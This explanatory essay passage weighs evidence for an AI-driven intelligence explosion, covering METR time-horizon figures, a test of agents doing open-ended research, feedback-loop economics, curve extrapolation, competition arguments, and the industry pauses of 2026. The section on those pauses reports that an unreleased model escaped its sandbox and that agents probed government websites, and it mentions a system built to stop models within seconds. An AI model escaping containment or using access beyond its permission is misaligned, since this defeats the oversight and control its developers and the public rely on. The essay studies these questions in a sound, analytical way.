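Staff estimates of their own productivity are even less reliable. Anthropic's researchers thought Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although they believed the tools had helped.

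### What outsiders have measured

A model's time horizon, METR's best-known measure, is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50 per cent success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The horizon reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated that Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours.

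METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find a model's horizon, testers need tasks long enough that the model often fails them. If a model can do most of the longest tasks, they cannot tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. This makes the measure less informative for the most capable models, which are the most relevant to the argument.

In the January figures, the time horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A strengthening feedback loop could cause such a speed-up, but so could higher spending on chips and staff. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year. The time horizons alone cannot show how much of the speed-up AI itself caused.

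Most tests of AI research also use problems that a computer can score, such as making a small model train faster. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have beaten human experts at several of these problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to test the parts of research that a computer can't score, including choosing a hypothesis and recognising that an approach has failed.

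Peer review is an unreliable way to judge research done by AI. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The results were then graded by the researchers who had written the original papers and had spent months on the same questions.

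The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards.

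The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments. They left more than half of their model budget unspent and exceeded the conference's length limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the questions with different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

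This is good evidence that the agents lacked research judgement, but it covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days for comparison, and NeurIPS rejects most human submissions too. Newer models have also come out since. Still, the result helps explain how AI could write most of a company's code without doubling the speed of its research.

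The writer Ramez Naam is sceptical for a similar reason. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines such figures into a test for self-sustaining acceleration, the kind that needs no extra staff or chips. In simplified form, the condition is:

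return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research, which is the ratio of their growth rates, is about 1. One unit of algorithmic progress, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks to measure capability. To meet the condition, each point must therefore add at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

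The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI gave researchers little or no measurable help. The fourfold gain claimed by the Anthropic researchers would amount to about 9 per cent a point, while 15 per cent would have required a gain of about ninefold. If AI has made research less than twice as fast, as the company's Risk Report suggests, the figure is under 5 per cent. The paper concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

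This conclusion is fragile, because 9 per cent is an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 19 per cent, above the threshold. The result also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The paper cites one estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent.

The index provides a rough check. The computing used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. With that growth, the best score should rise by 16 to 18 points a year if algorithms improve threefold a year, and by about 25 if they improve tenfold. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The lower estimate of algorithmic progress and the higher threshold therefore fit better.

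Passing the threshold might also speed up progress only briefly. If the code that runs a company's chips is 50 per cent efficient, for example, AI can at most double its efficiency. The acceleration could also be limited to tasks whose results computers can check, leaving AI not much better at the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked.

### The claim that self-improvement always plateaus

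El Louadi (2025) makes a much stronger claim than the economists do. He writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that every experiment designed to test self-improvement has produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off.

His evidence does not support this. He notes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models stopped improving after a few extra steps of reasoning, but a model that thinks longer about a problem is not redesigning itself. He points out that annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose nearly fivefold. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

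El Louadi's main graph shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated that line by applying a known scaling law to the growth in computing power. The line would be smooth whether or not AI had begun to improve itself.

Some AI systems have also improved the process that improves them. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own programming software and tests the changes, and Klainerman, who does not believe in the singularity, accepts that some changes also make it better at finding further ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. Neither has come close to a runaway process. People chose the tests used to decide which changes to keep, and a 1 per cent saving is tiny.

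Klainerman compares AI research to attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot get the components to sustain one another. He thinks AI research has likewise improved separate components under human direction without producing a system that keeps improving by itself. This is a fair description of the evidence so far, and a much safer claim than El Louadi's, but it doesn't show that the components will never work together.

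### What would favour each side

If the loop is strong, AI progress should keep accelerating even if companies add people and chips more slowly than they do now. But Claude could lead 80 per cent of Anthropic's research without the capabilities index rising any faster than before if the loop is weak. A rising share of automated work is therefore little evidence of a strong loop unless progress also speeds up.

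A company could separate the causes by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests instead asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone helped almost as much as doubling both, that would suggest that fears of a computing bottleneck are exaggerated. Companies could also publish how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI models, since there is currently no public data on this.

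Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers, which would show whether research judgement is improving. If the original researchers began to accept the agents' work, one of the best reasons for doubting that AI can automate research would be gone. Klainerman's view would look much stronger if several more generations of models became better engineers but still produced papers that experts rejected.

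In a METR study from August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction.

Local opposition to data centres may provide another test. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. If the supply of computing power starts to grow more slowly and AI keeps improving just as fast, it will be much harder to argue that chips were responsible for most of the progress.

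## Whether any of these futures is inevitable

Even if every measurement over the next few years pointed to a strong feedback loop, an intelligence explosion would be more likely but not inevitable. A war, a law or a change of mind could still stop work on AI. Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about AI's long-term effects mostly disagree about history and how technology changes, so knowing a lot about today's AI systems cannot settle their disagreement.

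### Strong and weak forms of belief and doubt

Strong transformationalists are certain that AI will transform society, while weak ones only think it probable. Fisher and Severini divide sceptics in a similar way. Weak sceptics think we can forecast technology over many decades, but they believe people who predict a singularity are using the wrong model. Strong sceptics think such long forecasts are worthless, or at least much less useful than short ones. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

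Strong scepticism about predicting technology does not support the claim that AGI will never arrive. If nobody can tell what technology will be like in 2080, nobody can rule out AGI by then.

According to Fisher and Severini, strong transformationalists have to be certain that non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, that history follows roughly the same pattern over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The existence of brains is a good reason to think machine intelligence is possible. The claims about history and growth depend on extrapolation.

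### Extending a curve

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off. But he argues that new technologies keep replacing old ones, each improving faster than the last, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He traces it back through human tools, brains and the first living things to the chemistry that followed the Big Bang, and he has called the singularity our "destiny".

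Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks progress as a whole also follows an S-curve. He argues that anything growing under competition eventually reaches a natural limit.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. In this invented example, a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every period.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
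|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five periods, nobody could tell from the data which column they were in. A curve can therefore fit the past very well and be almost no help in predicting where growth will stop. Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. If so, they disagree about how high the ceiling is, and we can't find that out by fitting more curves to history.

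Extrapolations of both kinds have failed. Henry Adams's "straight line to infinity" was due by 2025. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population figures and calculated, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the actual number. The trend had lasted for centuries, but it ended without reaching any physical limit. Population growth slowed from the late 1960s onwards, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

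Modis made the opposite mistake and set the ceiling too low. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, though he warned that this figure was only a rough illustration. Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent.

Fisher and Severini point out that technology could also switch between accelerating, growing steadily and stagnating, much as population growth sped up for centuries and then slowed.

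### Technology with a logic of its own

Another argument is that technology advances by itself, whatever anyone wants. Fisher and Severini find it in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. They complain that he sometimes treats exponential growth as a built-in property of technology and at other times attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has similarly called the coming progress "unstoppable".

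Some evidence supports a modest version of this view, that once the necessary ideas are available, stopping one person usually won't prevent an invention. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, and two inventors filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. But calculus required only paper and a few clever people, while training a leading AI model requires huge data centres, which depend on investors, electricity companies and governments.

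If demand, costs and incentives explain the growth, it will continue only as long as they support it. Governments can change all of them with taxes, liability laws or bans. Suleyman therefore has to explain why governments and companies would not use this power, and the usual explanation is competition.

### The argument from competition

Vinge's 1993 argument is more convincing because it explains who would develop advanced AI and why. The technology could bring enormous commercial and military advantages, and anyone who stopped developing it would leave those advantages to a rival. Every competitor can reason this way, so they might all continue even if they would all prefer everyone to stop.

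Chalmers once discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They agreed that the United States would not prevent the development of AI smarter than people, because preventing it would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

How hard it is to stop depends on what the rivals want. Suppose two companies can each pause or continue. If each would rather continue even when the other has paused, neither will pause unless someone forces them both to. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But if each would rather pause as long as the other does too, they mainly need a reliable way to check on each other. This is an assurance game, and the companies are much more likely to pause in it.

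Competition also doesn't guarantee that the work will succeed. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American government AI programme of the 1980s. The government spent a billion dollars on it, partly for fear that Japan would dominate the field, but the programme failed by its own standards.

The argument is weakest for mind uploading. Few people work on brain emulation, and a country that fell behind in it would not obviously be in danger. The first methods would probably destroy the brain, so anyone who tried them on a living person might be breaking laws against killing.

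AI Now argues that talk of inevitability serves the companies that build AI. If AGI is coming whatever anyone does, investors have a reason to keep paying for data centres, and governments have an excuse not to regulate. It cites the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he argued, people would not solve climate change by themselves and AGI might.

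A claim can be useful to the people who make it and still be true, so this criticism doesn't refute the argument from competition. But it does suggest that the argument, oddly, depends partly on people believing it. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. If those competitors thought AGI was distant, or that their rivals would stop too, they would have less reason to race.

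### What could stop the work

By "defeaters", Chalmers means anything that could prevent people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. He does not include everything that might prevent superintelligence, because that would make the claim "absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence" almost trivial. For example, if intelligence could not rise far above the human level, that would make his argument wrong rather than count as a defeater.

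Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, because people might lose interest in building more intelligent machines or actively prevent it. The machines might also decide not to build successors. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he thinks it is far from obvious that there will be any.

A believer in the singularity could reply that a single superhuman AI determined to build better successors would overcome any reluctance. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if such a system came first. If it came later, other systems of similar ability might be able to stop it.

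Attempts to restrain technologies have had mixed results. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, but scientists resumed the work under safety rules after a conference the following year. Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Many countries banned it after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and 30 years later there is still no confirmed case. Most countries have renounced biological weapons under a 1972 treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

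AI is harder to restrain than cloning because it offers far more money and power. But it may be easier to monitor than biological weapons, at least while the best models need large data centres. A laboratory that grows bacteria for weapons can look like an ordinary vaccine factory.

### The pauses of 2026

Leading AI companies began to hold back some of their own work in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company paused training again in September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI said it expected to need further pauses as the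 technology developed.

The second pause lasted about a week. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI has since introduced a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds. The company also dropped plans to release Astra's immediate successor, which had done worse in safety tests. But a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on ARC Prize's leaderboard by December.

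Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from data, from November to January.

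*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that even six weeks is "very substantial" in this race. He writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of the lead over China.

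Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to competitive pressure. UNN also reports an estimate by METR that AI is helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, so a waiting period could noticeably slow their improvement.

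Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic has given up. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic released new models ten days before it sold shares to the public in November. The critic still believes the delay is real, because the company had disclosed it in its prospectus, where a false statement would have legal consequences.

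These events count against the strongest version of the competition argument, that nobody ever stops while a rival continues. Anthropic delayed its model without waiting for its competitors to agree. But the pauses were short, and both companies intend to continue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and his colleagues call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but propose limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people.

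The American government has shown less interest in slowing down. The Associated Press and CBS News reported in September that President Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". But he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies that month, and his government agreed to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents.

### Choosing an outcome or delaying it

The pauses show that a company can delay a particular model by weeks or months. They provide very little evidence that anyone could prevent AGI, because nobody was trying to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build it first.

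A longer halt would probably need rules that apply to every company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on a capability level that none would exceed until they could monitor their models better. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the error score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they would be.

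Such a limit would be hard to enforce. Companies use different data, so their scores are not comparable, and training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants several measures and common standards, but so far this is only a proposal.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that AI companies should pause research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei seems to think that slowing down within the United States could be enough to make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job. If Lifland is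 right about how long the safety work will take, the pauses of 2026 were far too short.

An agreement that could fail at any time will not necessarily fail eventually, so restraint may do more than delay the inevitable. As an invented example, suppose that an international ban has a 20 per cent chance of failing in each decade. It then has about a 33 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and an 11 per cent chance of lasting a century, and it will almost certainly fail in the end. But if the chance of failure halves every decade, from 20 per cent to 10 and then 5, the ban has about a 65 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

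The danger might also grow. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of training a model of a given ability, so a ban that had to cover only a few companies at first might later have to cover thousands. A ban that also slowed research on algorithms and chips would be easier to maintain, though it would require countries to give up more.

Even if people could only delay AGI, not prevent it, the delay might affect what kind of AGI they built. Ten more years could give governments time to write laws and researchers time to learn how to control the systems. Amodei similarly argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, as well as on whether they build it.

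### What forecasters expect

Forecasters rarely treat AGI as certain. In a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050. These answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance that the panel would still not agree it had arrived by 2100.

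Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, are much earlier. In July 2026 the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Forecasters consider an event about as likely to happen before its median date as after it. The dates differ partly because the institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

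The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Fisher and Severini criticise the surveys behind Bostrom's 2014 book, in which respondents thought human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Most respondents came from conferences organised by the people who ran the polls, and researchers who take AGI seriously may have been more willing to answer. Such forecasts are still better than a bare claim that AGI is inevitable, because people can compare them with what happens.

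### Multiplying the steps

AGI is only part of the future that some futurists describe. To estimate the chance that people will escape death by moving into computers after an intelligence explosion, we have to multiply the chances of all the steps. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
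|---|---|---|
| Nothing stops AI research this century | 90% | 90% |
| Researchers build AGI by 2100 | 90% | 81% |
| AGI leads to an intelligence explosion | 70% | 57% |
| Someone emulates a human brain | 70% | 40% |
| The emulation is conscious | 80% | 32% |
| The original person survives in it | 60% | 19% |

Every step is more likely than not, but the chance of the whole sequence is only 19 per cent. Someone who found each step convincing could easily believe that the whole sequence was probable.

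Multiplying the probabilities can also make a future look less likely than it is. The steps affect one another, since superintelligent machines would presumably be much better than people at emulating brains. If we ignored this and gave emulation a 30 per cent chance, as we might without knowing whether an intelligence explosion had happened, the final figure would fall to 8 per cent. The table also leaves out other routes to the same result. People might emulate a brain without an intelligence explosion, and the probability of that would have to be added.

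Dividing almost anything into enough steps can also make it look unlikely. Twenty steps with a 90 per cent chance each have only a 12 per cent chance of all happening if they are independent, but some may be nearly certain once the others have happened. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or about 2 per cent overall, and Trump won the nomination. One success doesn't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is usually much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 per cent.
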